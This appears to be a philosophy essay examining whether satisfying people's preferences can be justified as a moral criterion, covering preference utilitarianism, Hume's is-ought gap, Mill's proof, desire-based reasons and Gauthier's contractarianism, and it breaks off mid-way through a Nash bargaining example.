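# Preference Satisfaction as a Moral Criterion

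## What the principle says and what it would take to justify it

Many moral arguments assume that a person's wanting something counts in favour of their getting it. The general principle behind this assumption is that people should be given what they prefer. Its best-known form in moral philosophy is preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total satisfaction of preferences among everyone it affects, with stronger preferences counting for more.

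The classical utilitarians of the nineteenth century worked with pleasure and pain rather than preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the switch to preferences began in economics. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that since nobody could measure pleasure accurately, social scientists should settle for comparisons such as "this person prefers X to Y". As doubts about pleasure spread, utilitarian philosophers also looked for a new foundation, and some settled on preferences.

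Philosophers disagree about whether the principle needs any defence. *Preferences*, a collection of essays on the role of desires in practical reasoning, opens with two opposing quotations. William James held that any creature's demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake unless another creature's demand conflicts with it, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed. John Rawls held that a compelling desire is no more an argument for its own satisfaction than a strong conviction is an argument for its own truth.

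### Preferences and their satisfaction

A preference is a comparative attitude in which someone wants one state of affairs more than another. It always belongs to somebody, so "Ann prefers tea to coffee" states a preference, while "tea is better than coffee" does not. People also have preferences about things they will never get to choose, such as which lottery ticket wins, so a preference is different from a choice. In this vocabulary, wanting something means preferring that it happen rather than not happen.

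A person's preference is satisfied when the world is as they prefer. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, says that a person's preference that p is satisfied if and only if p. The person need not know that p or feel anything about it.

The word "satisfaction" is misleading here because it usually refers to a feeling, and a preference can be satisfied without that feeling. Parfit (1984) gives an example in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. You meet a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and you sympathize and strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again. Later the stranger recovers, but you never hear of it. Your preference is satisfied because the stranger recovered, but you feel no satisfaction because you don't know it happened.

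Philosophers sometimes call this case the stranger on the train, as *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* does, but the name merges two examples from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The sick stranger appears in an appendix. In the body of the book, Parfit imagines a healthy woman on a train who describes her life's ambitions to him, so that he comes to want her to succeed. The merged name is convenient and does no harm.

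People can also feel satisfied when their preferences are not satisfied. Suppose a scientist's strongest desire is to solve a certain problem, and she falsely believes for the rest of her life that she has solved it. Parfit points out that knowing and falsely believing are not different experiences, so her life feels exactly as it would if she had succeeded. Her preference is still unsatisfied, because she wanted to solve the problem and did not.

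### How gambles measure strength

To add preferences up, we have to know how strong they are. Philosophers define the strength of a preference as how much more someone wants one thing than another, and the usual way to measure it numerically is to look at the risks the person would take.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the method with fruit. Someone likes bananas most, strawberries second and coconuts least. We give the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut a utility of 0, then offer her a choice between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields either a banana or a coconut. We adjust the chance of the banana until she is indifferent. If that chance is 80%, the strawberry has a utility of 0.8. The difference in utility is then 0.8 between coconut and strawberry and 0.2 between strawberry and banana, so she prefers a strawberry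 to a coconut four times as strongly as she prefers a banana to a strawberry. If she had been indifferent at a 10% chance instead, the strawberry's utility would have been 0.1, close to the coconut's.

A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. For this gamble, that is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the same as the utility of the strawberry, which is why she is indifferent between them. An even chance of a strawberry or a coconut would have an expected utility of 0.4. If her preferences meet a few consistency conditions, she will always prefer the option with the higher expected utility.

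John Harsanyi, an economist and a leading defender of preference utilitarianism, argued that people's willingness to take risks matters morally because it is evidence of how much the outcome matters to them. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982), he considered a man who risks his life to get a university education by escaping from a despotic government that tried to deny him one. Taking that risk is good evidence that the education matters enormously to him, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with giving it a high social priority on that basis.

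This seems right but incomplete. The man's gamble is evidence of how much he cares, and people care about many things besides themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists concern for other people, views about social justice, and commitment to traditions among the influences on choice. A person may take a great risk for a cause from which they will gain nothing. So we need a further argument to show that a strong preference indicates a large benefit to the person who has it.

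Gambles also cannot support interpersonal comparisons, which are judgments that one person's preference or well-being is greater than another's. Preference utilitarians need such judgments. The numbers 0 and 1 for the coconut and the banana were arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. If we multiplied all of this person's utilities by ten and added fifty, they would describe the same preferences. Gambles therefore show how her preferences compare with one another, but not whether she wants a strawberry more than Bob does.

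### The cycling teacher

*Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (Rabinowicz 2009) gives the example of a university teacher who has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, at the department, without fixing a time. The secretary phones to say that the students have arrived and are waiting. The weather is beautiful, and the teacher would much rather cycle in than drive. The students dislike waiting and would rather he drove, so that he gets there as soon as possible.

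Let a plus sign mark a preference for his cycling and a minus sign a preference against it. The teacher's preference has strength +4, John's −3 and Mary's −2. Neither student's preference is as strong as the teacher's, but together they outweigh it:

4 − 3 − 2 = −1

Under preference utilitarianism, then, the teacher ought to drive.

The sum makes sense only if all three numbers are on the same scale. Rabinowicz calls this assumption "highly contentious" and grants it for the sake of argument. If the right way to compare the teacher with his students gave his preference twice the weight, the sum would be 8 − 3 − 2 = +3, and he ought to cycle. His own attitude to gambles would not determine which calculation is correct.

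### Three claims that people run together

Someone who thinks the teacher should take account of what John and Mary want might be making any of three claims, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

One claim is about well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. In its simplest form, which Heathwood gives in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the claim is that getting what they want is good in itself for people and not getting it is bad in itself for them. Most who hold this view add that the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit. In the example, the claim implies that a ride in the sun would be good for the teacher and a long wait would be bad for the students, but it doesn't yet imply anything about what the teacher should do.

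The stranger on the train is a problem for this claim. If every satisfied preference is good for its owner, then the stranger's recovery made your life go better, even though you never found out about it. Parfit thought this implausible and rejected the theory. He considered an alternative, the Success Theory, which counts only people's desires about their own lives. It is hard to say which desires those are. Parfit imagines an exile who can never learn what happens to his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, that frustrates one of his desires, but on the Success Theory it is not bad for him. If the children's lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in raising them, it is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and failed. The distinction between these cases is intelligible but not sharp. Parfit did not count that against the theory, since he saw no reason why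 it should always be clear what would be best for someone.

A different claim is that anyone's preference gives other people some reason to act. On this view, the teacher has a reason to hurry simply because John wants him to. An egoist might accept the claim about well-being and agree that John is worse off for waiting, but deny that this gives him any reason to act. Parfit describes such a position, on which each person can rationally ignore desires that are not their own. It is also possible to accept the claim about reasons without the one about well-being. Perhaps your wish that the stranger recover gives a doctor some slight extra reason to help, even though the recovery would do nothing for you.

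The claim about reasons is also modest, since "some reason" may be weak and other considerations may defeat it. If the teacher had promised to come by the quickest route, someone who accepts such reasons could still say that the promise settled the matter, whatever the sum.

Full preference utilitarianism goes much further, combining the three parts into which Sen and Williams divide utilitarianism. Welfarism is the view that the value of a state of affairs depends only on people's welfare or, in this version, on how far their preferences are satisfied. Sum-ranking is the view that one state is better than another if its total is higher. Consequentialism is the view that one should choose actions by the value of the states of affairs they lead to.

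One can give up any of these and keep the rest. Someone could replace sum-ranking with a rule that keeps the largest single frustration as small as possible. That rule would require the teacher to cycle, because driving frustrates a preference of strength 4 and cycling frustrates none stronger than 3. Someone who gives up consequentialism might agree that the outcome is better if he drives, and still think that a person is entitled to decide how to travel to work.

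One can reject welfarism and still hold that preferences matter. Sen and Williams distinguish the claim that a thing has value only if someone desires it from the claim that its value is measured by how strongly people desire it. In their example, Mr A would rather not read a certain book but wishes even more strongly that Ms B not read it. One could accept that both wishes count and still give more weight to the weaker one, on the ground that only his own reading is his business. A preference utilitarian who takes strength as the only measure cannot do this. Sen and Williams complain that utilitarianism treats people much as a study of national petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks, since it no longer matters who contributed what once one has the total.

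### What a justification has to explain

The teacher's desire to cycle is a fact about his psychology. Purely factual premises like this do not seem to entail that he has a reason to cycle, or that others should let him. This is the is-ought gap, usually traced to David Hume. Sen and Williams raise a similar problem for economists who define value by choice. "Whatever is most valuable" is a sensible answer to someone who asks what to choose, but answering "whatever I would choose" when asked what is most valuable makes the question trivial. They allow that it may be true that people ought to choose what they do choose, but say this would need justifying.

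A full justification of preference utilitarianism has to do more than cross the gap. It must first explain why a preference gives its owner a reason. On a rival account, the teacher's reason for cycling is the sunshine and the pleasure of the ride, and his preference is merely his response to them. Parfit draws the same contrast between a theory on which being deceived is bad for people because they don't want it and one on which they don't want it because it is bad for them. If the second theory is right, satisfying preferences is at best a fairly reliable way of giving people things that are good for other reasons.

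The justification must also explain why one person's preference gives other people a reason to act. Thomas Nagel distinguishes two kinds of reason, in definitions quoted in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009). A reason is agent-neutral if one can state it in general form without essential reference to the person who has it. For example, the fact that an act would reduce the wretchedness in the world is a reason for anyone to do it. A reason is agent-relative if that reference is essential. John's reason to get the meeting started might be a reason only for John. Parfit notes that defenders of self-interest have to insist on agent-relative reasons, because if each person's reason to promote their own interests were a reason for everyone, everyone would have equal reason to promote the interests of all.

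The usual next step is to appeal to impartiality, the requirement that a moral verdict not change when people merely swap places. If the teacher ought to drive, then driving must also be right in an imagined case where he is waiting, with John's wants, and John has the bicycle and the teacher's wants. This rules out giving the teacher's preference extra weight because it is his, but it doesn't obviously rule out giving no weight to anybody's preferences, which would also treat everyone alike. Richard Hare, whose theory the cycling example was designed to test, hoped to derive the missing reason for giving preferences weight from the meaning of "ought".

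Finally, the justification must explain why anyone should add the reasons together. John's preference and Mary's belong to two different people, and nobody in the story has a preference of strength 5 against the bicycle. The justification must therefore explain why the teacher, whose preference is the strongest of the three, should yield to a total that no one feels. In a chapter of Sen and Williams's volume, T. M. Scanlon describes how natural adding can seem. If only individual well-being counts, no individual counts for more than another, and all that matters in each case is how much that person's well-being is affected, then the aim of maximising the total seems to follow. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted, and Harsanyi finally gave compelling arguments for it, working from the theory of choice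 under risk.

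## Deriving the principle from facts about what people want

The is-ought gap goes back to a paragraph Hume published in 1740. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he complained that moral writers would reason for a while about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". He thought that "ought" expresses a new relation, so a writer who introduces it should explain it and give a reason why it could follow from entirely different relations, which seemed inconceivable to him.

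Hume asked for an explanation here but did not prove that none was possible. His larger target in this chapter was the view that reason alone discovers right and wrong. He argued that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find passions, motives, choices and thoughts, but no vice until you notice your own disapproval. Hume was therefore willing to tie morality to facts about human feeling, but his complaint still applies to anyone who treats "people want this" as if it already contained "people ought to have this".

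### Why a logical ban is hard to state

Later philosophers turned Hume's remark into a rule of logic, often called Hume's Law, that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that the rule fails in this simple form. Pigden (2025) gives Prior's best-known example in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name. The premise "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an either/or statement is true whenever one of its halves is true.

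If that either/or statement is a moral claim, we have derived a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So one of the two arguments must break the rule.

The argument from the popularity of tea is clearly suspect, since it would be just as valid if we replaced "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". Pigden based a repair on this observation in 1989. On his account, new vocabulary can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it can be replaced in this way without affecting the argument's validity. This restriction is not specific to "ought", since we also cannot derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that do not mention them.

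In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell proves a different version of the law. She considers a set of possible worlds, some of which count as ideal, and treats "it ought to be that p" as true when p holds in every ideal world. A sentence is normative if changing only which worlds count as ideal could turn it from true to false, and descriptive otherwise.

Suppose that some descriptive premises are true and that changing which worlds are ideal would make the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they would still be true after the change, so they don't entail the conclusion. The only exceptions are arguments whose premises guarantee the conclusion whichever worlds are ideal.

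Prior's argument from the popularity of tea is one of these exceptions. If tea-drinking is common, the either/or statement is true whatever the ideals are. The premises of his other argument are normative when taken together, since a change of ideals can make them false. The exception also covers the objection in Vranas's (2010) *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”* that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", because whatever holds in every possible world also holds in all the ideal ones.

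None of these exceptions lets us derive what people ought to get from what they prefer. "Ann prefers tea to coffee" stays true whichever worlds we count as ideal, but "Ann ought to get tea" becomes false if we count as ideal a possible world in which she gets none. So her preference does not entail that she ought to get tea. Adding facts about how strongly she prefers tea, or about what everyone else prefers, would make no difference.

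There can be truths about what people ought to get even though facts about what they want don't entail them. Pigden points out that claims about the past don't entail substantive claims about the future for much the same reason, and nobody infers from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false. A principle connecting preferences to reasons could be true, even necessarily true, without being a truth of logic. But anyone who wants to derive preference utilitarianism from psychology needs such a principle as a premise, and has to say why we should believe it.

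### Mill's proof

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His claim is about happiness rather than preferences, but his evidence for it is what people want. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) divides the argument into three steps: happiness is desirable as an end, the general happiness is desirable as an end, and nothing except happiness is.

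Mill began by arguing that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. The usual objection is that "visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" must mean "worth desiring" for the argument to reach a conclusion about value. *J. S. Mill's “Proof” Of The Principle Of Utility* records the charge that Mill deduced a value judgment from a factual statement.

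Mill may have been offering evidence for the principle of utility rather than deducing it. He used the word "evidence", and he had already said that ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary sense. Sayre-McCord (2009) opens *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility* by asking how many serious mistakes a brilliant philosopher can make in one paragraph, but subtitles the paper "a more than half-hearted defense". If Mill was offering evidence, he needs the premise that people's desires are a reasonably good guide to what is worth having.

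I think many people would accept that wanting something is evidence that it is worth having, but this premise gives preferences the wrong role for a preference utilitarian. If my wanting something is only evidence of its worth, there is no point in giving it to me once we learn that the evidence was misleading. We should then try to give people what is worth wanting, and consult their preferences to find out what that is.

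Mill then argued that since each person's happiness is good for that person, the happiness of all must be good for all of them taken together. Critics call this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole. Every runner in a race may want to come first, but it doesn't follow that the runners collectively want everyone to come first. Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then their sum must be a good, not that each person's happiness is a good to everybody else.

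This clears him of the fallacy, but only by assuming that what is good *for* A is also simply good, and that different people's goods can be added together. An egoist can reject both assumptions.

Mill argued that people desire nothing but happiness, so he had to explain apparent counterexamples such as money. People first want money for what it buys, but some come to want it for itself. Mill replied that money has then become part of their happiness. He thought desiring a thing and finding it pleasant were "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact". Parfit's case of the sick stranger makes this hard to accept, because you want the stranger to recover, which is different from wanting the pleasant belief that he has.

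If we drop Mill's claim that people ultimately desire only happiness and keep the rest of his proof, we get something close to the preference principle. Whatever people want for its own sake is then desirable, including money, fame and the recovery of strangers. Mill would not have liked this result. Brian Barry (2008), in *Rationality and Want-Satisfaction*, points to Mill's remark that a being with low capacities for enjoyment has the best chance of satisfying them fully. Mill thought it was a confusion to infer that such a being is happier.

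Reaching a conclusion about morality takes a further step because, as 1000-Word Philosophy stresses, Mill's principle of utility is about what is desirable as an end and not directly about which acts are right. Mill argued that if happiness is the sole end of human action, promoting it must be the test of all conduct, and therefore of moral conduct. Someone who believes that promises or rights limit how we may pursue good ends will not accept this argument.

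### Building the value into a definition

Hull (1997), in *How to Derive Morality from Hume's Maxim*, attempts a derivation that accepts Hume's point from the start. He supposes that we can measure empirically how much a person's various preferences matter to them, and he defines morality as a universally valid way of determining the relative weight of different people's preferences.

Each person's most important preference serves as their unit, and we express their other preferences as fractions of it. We still need to find the right exchange rate between one person's unit and another's. Hull treats the resulting weights as rights to satisfaction instead of adding them up, because he thinks utilitarians ignore whose preference is whose. If two people want shares of something divisible and their preferences weigh 3 and 2, then, all else being equal, they should get shares in the ratio 3 to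 2.

Hull cheerfully admits that any trick in his derivation must lie in his suppositions, and it lies in his definition of morality. Someone who thinks that cruelty is wrong regardless of what anyone prefers, or that some preferences deserve no weight, will reply that he has defined something else. Even if we call the weighing of preferences "morality", we still need a reason to let it govern what we do.

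### What any agent must want

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), started from the wants that nobody who acts at all can be without. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts has a purpose and regards that purpose as good, at least good enough to act for.
2. She can't achieve her purposes without freedom and well-being, so she must regard these as necessary goods.
3. She must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them away.
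4. Her ground for the claim is only that she is an agent with purposes, so she must grant the same right to every other such agent.

Gewirth used "well-being" to mean the general conditions of successful action, such as life, health and basic abilities, which is narrower than how well someone's life goes. The last step of his argument applies universalizability, and most of the problems are in the earlier move from "I need this" to "I have a right to this". Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something for one's purposes is quite different from being entitled to it.

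Gewirth replied that if an agent denies that others ought to leave her freedom alone, she accepts that they may take it away, which seems to conflict with her view that she must have it. But the two views are consistent. A chess player must protect her king to win, and she will do everything she can to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty not to attack. Similarly, I can regard something as indispensable to me and still think you are permitted to take it, however much I'd resent your doing so. To rule this out, we need a premise that my needs give you duties.

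Even if Gewirth's argument succeeded, it would show that everyone has rights to freedom and well-being, not that people's preferences should be satisfied. If the teacher cycles to the department, John and Mary have a dull wait, but they keep their freedom and their ability to act, so those rights don't settle what he should do. The rights also don't become stronger when someone wants something more. This is because Gewirth relies on what any agent must want, whatever else she wants, so the particular preferences that distinguish the teacher from his students play no part.

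### Identifying the good with the desired

Ethical naturalists hold that observation and science can discover facts about value. Some of them propose that for something to be good for Ann is simply for her to want it or, on Peter Railton's more careful account, for a fully informed Ann to want her actual self to want it. If so, no further step is needed to get from what she wants to what is good for her, because these are the same fact described in two ways.

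The classic objection is the open-question argument in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "desired", anyone who understood the words would know that whatever someone desires is good, just as they know that a bachelor is unmarried. But whether a desired thing is good seems to be a real question. Someone who learns that a friend wants heroin can sensibly wonder whether getting it would be good for him. Sinhababu's *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* quotes Moore's warning that nobody can foist "The good is the desired" on us as the very meaning of the word.

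Naturalists usually reply that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. "This is water, but is it H2O?" was an open question before chemists discovered water's composition, even though water had always been H2O. Sinhababu, who identifies goodness with pleasure, replies similarly. He doesn't claim that this identity is true by definition, so he can treat "Famine is good" as coherent but false.

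I think this reply shows that Moore's argument fails as a test of the identity, but naturalists still have to support that identity. Chemists could point to everything that the composition of water explains. The best comparable evidence for the desire account may be Railton's idea that a person's good can't be something she wouldn't care about at all even if she were rational and aware of it. It would be strange to tell Ann that opera is an important part of her good if no amount of information or experience could get her to care about it.

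But this supports only the claim that nothing is good for Ann unless she would want it under suitable conditions. It doesn't follow that everything she wants is good for her, and preference utilitarians who rely on a theory of well-being need a claim much closer to that. You could easily still want the stranger to recover if you were fully informed, but it would be doubtful whether his recovery benefits you. Even showing that Ann's good consists in getting what she wants would not show that the rest of us have a reason to promote it.

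### Desires as reasons for their owner

A Humean theory of reasons seems to let us derive people's reasons directly from their desires, without first asking what is good for them. In Sinhababu's example, seeing Michelangelo eat pizza gives us evidence that he wants to, and on the Humean theory this desire explains why he has a reason to eat it.

Bernard Williams defended an influential view of this kind in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to be motivated to do it. The deliberation has to be sound because people make mistakes. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. He wants to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to. Williams thought that a person's reasons must be able to explain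 what they would do if they deliberated correctly, and that a consideration unconnected to anything they care about could not explain this.

Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), compares two people invited to the same party. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley, and the obvious explanation is the difference in what they want. On Schroeder's theory, a fact gives someone a reason when it helps explain why an action would promote something they desire. This implies that people have reasons to do a great many things. Schroeder accepts that you have a reason to eat your car, since it contains your daily requirement of iron, though he thinks the reason has almost no weight.

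He also denies that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it. Preference utilitarians need a preference's strength to determine how much it counts, so one of the most developed defences of desire-based reasons doesn't support their way of weighing preferences, even for a single person.

Parfit and Scanlon reject the whole approach. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon uses Warren Quinn's example of a man with a powerful urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. His urge seems to give him no reason to turn one on, except perhaps to get rid of the urge. Scanlon thinks that in ordinary cases people's reasons come from whatever seems good about the things they want.

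In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit describes the opposite case, in which someone seems to have a reason without a desire. He imagines a person who knows that an act will lead to agony later but has no desire to avoid that agony, even after ideal deliberation. On a theory like Williams's, this person has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit finds this so implausible that he thinks we should reject the theory.

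Defenders can reply that the radio man has a bare compulsion, not a desire in the relevant sense, and that the person facing agony is so unlike us that our intuitions about him are unreliable. Matters of taste are also awkward for Scanlon and Parfit. If you and I differ only in that you prefer chocolate and I prefer vanilla, our preferences seem to give us different reasons. Scanlon and Parfit can reply that the reasons come from the enjoyment each of us would get. To separate the views, we need a preference whose satisfaction brings no enjoyment and whose object has nothing else to recommend it. I find it hard to see any reason to satisfy such a preference.

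But suppose Williams and Schroeder are right, and Michelangelo's desire for pizza gives him a reason to get some. On their theories, my reasons depend on my own desires, so I have a reason to help him only if doing so would serve something I care about. Similarly, the teacher has a reason to hurry if he wants his students to be content or to think well of him. If he wants neither, John's impatience gives him no reason to hurry.

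So the account that most easily derives reasons from desires makes it hard to show that one person's desires give other people reasons. Schroeder hopes that any desire would support some moral reasons, so that everybody has them. This could explain why we all have a reason not to be cruel, for example, but it wouldn't give us a general reason to satisfy people's preferences. A preference utilitarian could instead assert that anyone's desire gives everyone a reason to satisfy it, but this is the agent-neutral principle that we were trying to derive. Hare hoped to reach it by treating preferences as prescriptions, which requires a theory about moral language as well as facts about what people want.

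### Whether introspection favours pleasure

Some philosophers think that we can experience value directly. If they are right, we can draw a conclusion about what is good from at least one kind of fact. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, whose work Sinhababu discusses, argues that we get the concept of goodness from pleasure, as children get the concept of yellow from seeing yellow things. In her view, goodness is a felt quality of pleasure, and we know that pleasure is good because we have felt it and noticed what it is like.

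Sinhababu is sympathetic, but he adds an argument of his own to show that pleasure is good universally and not just from the point of view of the person enjoying it:

1. Something is good if and only if all possible moral perceivers should be pleased by it.
2. A perceiver should be pleased by something if and only if it makes their pleasure an accurate representation.
3. The only thing that makes pleasure accurate for all perceivers is pleasure.

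It follows that something is good if and only if it is pleasure. The argument is based on the idea that hope, delight and horror represent the world, somewhat as pictures do. A picture is accurate when it looks like its subject, and empathy is accurate when I feel what you feel. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate when what we hope for is pleasant too. Delight in famine is inaccurate, like seeing a trapezoid when looking at a triangle.

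The second premise introduces the value. Someone can agree that a person's delight doesn't resemble what they are delighted about and still ask why feelings should resemble their objects. Sinhababu answers that accuracy is the general norm for experiences that represent reality, but this answer works only if moral feelings represent reality. The third premise is also open to doubt. He defends resemblance mainly by arguing that other naturalistic accounts of accuracy would make different things good for different perceivers. Someone who doubts that these feelings have any universal standard can accept that result.

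If the argument works, it supports a rival to preference satisfaction. The scientist who wrongly believes that she has solved her problem feels all the pleasure of success without getting what she wanted, and you get no pleasure from the stranger's recovery if you never learn that your wish came true. A preference utilitarian could not easily copy the method. I can learn by introspection what I want and how I feel, but not whether my preference is satisfied, and satisfied preferences have no feeling common to them all.

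### Taking the principle as basic

Barry defends the value of satisfying wants without claiming to derive it from anything. His thesis is that, if we hold everyone's actual wants fixed, things are better when one person gets more of what they want and nobody else gets less. This version of the Pareto principle doesn't cover cases where satisfying one person means frustrating another, and Barry rejects adding up everyone's good.

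He restricts the thesis to the wants people already have because he doesn't think it implies anything about which wants they should acquire. For example, a football fan wants her team to win, but it would be a misunderstanding to tell her that she should therefore switch to a team with better prospects. Barry uses the same restriction to answer worries about preferences that adapt to circumstances.

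At the end of the essay, he concedes that he has offered no proof of the thesis. He has "no idea how one would set about trying to show it", beyond pointing out that we all value getting what we want and try to get it. This is close to Mill's evidence and has the same limits, since my pursuit of what I want shows that I value getting it but not that you should.

That may not be a serious problem. Every moral theory has to start somewhere, and Mill was surely right that we can give considerations for or against a starting point even if we can't deduce it from something else. Barry gives several in favor of this one. If somebody really doesn't want caviar, he notes, it is wasteful to give him a pound of it and obnoxious to force him to eat it, however much he might be missing. He also thinks that we could hardly care what children grow up to want unless it mattered whether they get it.

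A third consideration is political. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court allowed states to criminalise consensual homosexual sex based on a majority's belief that it was immoral. Barry argues that anyone who defends such laws by appeal to community standards must hold that satisfying some wants is intrinsically bad even when it harms nobody, which his thesis denies. I think this is a good reason to like the thesis, but not a decisive one, since Barry agrees that one can oppose such laws as unfair without accepting the thesis.

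Barry's starting thesis is attractive because it is weak enough for people with very different ideas of the good to accept. A hedonist can say that people generally get more pleasure when they get what they want. Someone who puts spiritual achievement first can say that satisfying other wants still has some value, though perhaps much less. For these people the thesis isn't basic, since they have a further explanation of why it is usually true.

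Preference utilitarians need to establish much more. They need every preference to count, including those whose satisfaction makes no difference to anyone's experience. They also need a preference's strength to determine how much it counts, and the total to override the interests of the person who loses. I don't think it is a logical mistake to take all this as basic, but hedonists and believers in rights can take their own principles as basic too. Preference utilitarians then need some reason to prefer their starting point, and the fact that people want things doesn't provide one, since all sides accept it.

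## Deriving it from self-interest

Even egoists think their own preferences matter, and contractarians try to build morality on that, without assuming that anyone cares about others. Each of us can better satisfy our own preferences in a society where people keep their promises and leave one another alone than in one where they don't. So each of us has a reason to accept rules that require this if others will accept them too.

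The arguments from desire could give the teacher a reason to satisfy his own desires, but not John's. Contractarians accept this and look for situations in which the teacher can get something he wants only by doing what John wants.

### Why egoists do badly

The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher David Gauthier, who sketched it in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) and developed it in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He illustrates the problem with a game in which two people each show one side of a coin. They get $2 each if both show heads and $1 each if both show tails. If they differ, the one showing tails wins $3 and the other loses $3.

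In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, tails pays better whatever the other player does. If the other player shows heads, tails wins $3 rather than $2, and if the other player shows tails, it wins $1 rather than losing $3. Two egoists will therefore both show tails and get $1 each, when they could have had $2 each by both showing heads.

The same thing happens in larger groups. In another of Gauthier's examples, ten people can each pay $5 for a unit of a public good, and each unit is worth $1 to every one of them. If they all pay, each comes out $5 ahead. But a person who pays $5 gets back only $1 from their own contribution, so egoists pay nothing and get nothing.

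As Gauthier recognises, this doesn't yet show that any individual egoist is making a mistake. Each does the best he can given what the others do, and can fairly say he is the victim of their choices rather than his own. Thomas Hobbes's solution in *Leviathan* (1651) was a sovereign who punishes people for breaking their agreements. The threat of punishment would work on egoists, but enforcement takes resources, and the threat would give them no reason to keep an agreement they could safely break.

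### Why keep the agreement

Gauthier answers that egoists would do better if they became a different kind of person. A conditional cooperator shows heads if she expects the other player to show heads, and tails otherwise. When two conditional cooperators meet and can read each other's intentions, they get $2 each. An egoist whose intentions are equally easy to read gets only $1, because nobody will show him heads. He makes the most of his opportunities, but they are worse than a conditional cooperator's. An egoist who could choose his character would therefore choose to stop being an egoist.

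This argument doesn't rely on reputation. Gauthier applies it even to someone who will face only one such choice in her life, as long as the other player can tell beforehand what she is like.

Whether cooperators do better than egoists depends on how well people can tell them apart. Suppose that half the population are conditional cooperators, that two cooperators recognise each other nine times out of ten (and otherwise both show tails), and that an egoist fools a cooperator one time in ten. Cooperators then average $1.25 a game and egoists $1.10. If egoists fool cooperators two times in ten, cooperators average $1.05 and egoists $1.20, so egoists do better. Gauthier accepts that how well people can tell is an empirical matter, and expects cooperators to get better at recognising one another. But egoists also have an incentive to get better at pretending.

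In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) raises a problem that remains even if everyone can read everyone else perfectly. Suppose the other player has seen that you are a conditional cooperator and has already chosen heads. You adopted that disposition because it benefited you, but it can't benefit you any further, and you would now gain by dropping it and showing tails. The other player can foresee this, so he won't choose heads in the first place. You could try to make your disposition irrevocable, but then you would cooperate because you couldn't help it, not because it was rational.

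Gauthier could reply that a rational person acts on whichever disposition is best overall, and that only people who will stick to cooperating get others to cooperate with them. MacIntosh answers that the best overall disposition changes once the other player has chosen. He proposes changing your preferences instead. If you come to prefer cooperating with people who have suitable preferences, then you are doing what you most want when you cooperate with them. This describes many decent people quite well, but it only helps those who can change what they want when doing so would benefit them.

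Gauthier later went further. A review of his selected writings, *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his late view that the orthodox theory of rational choice is mistaken and should be replaced by one based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could have more without someone else having less.) On the new theory, it is rational to keep the agreement. But the original argument was attractive because it started from the egoist's own view of rationality, and an egoist can now ask why he should accept a different one.

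### What the parties would agree to

In the coin game, only one agreement is sensible. Usually several are, and people disagree about which is best. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases. For each option, we work out how much each person gains over their fallback, which is what they would get without an agreement. We then multiply the gains and choose the option with the largest product.

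Suppose Ann and Bob are thinking of running a market stall together. They have to choose between two arrangements and can't do so by lottery. Arrangement X gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob a utility of 2, while arrangement Y gives Ann 6 and Bob 5. At first, neither has other prospects, so their fallbacks are both 0. Then someone offers Ann a job worth 5 to her.

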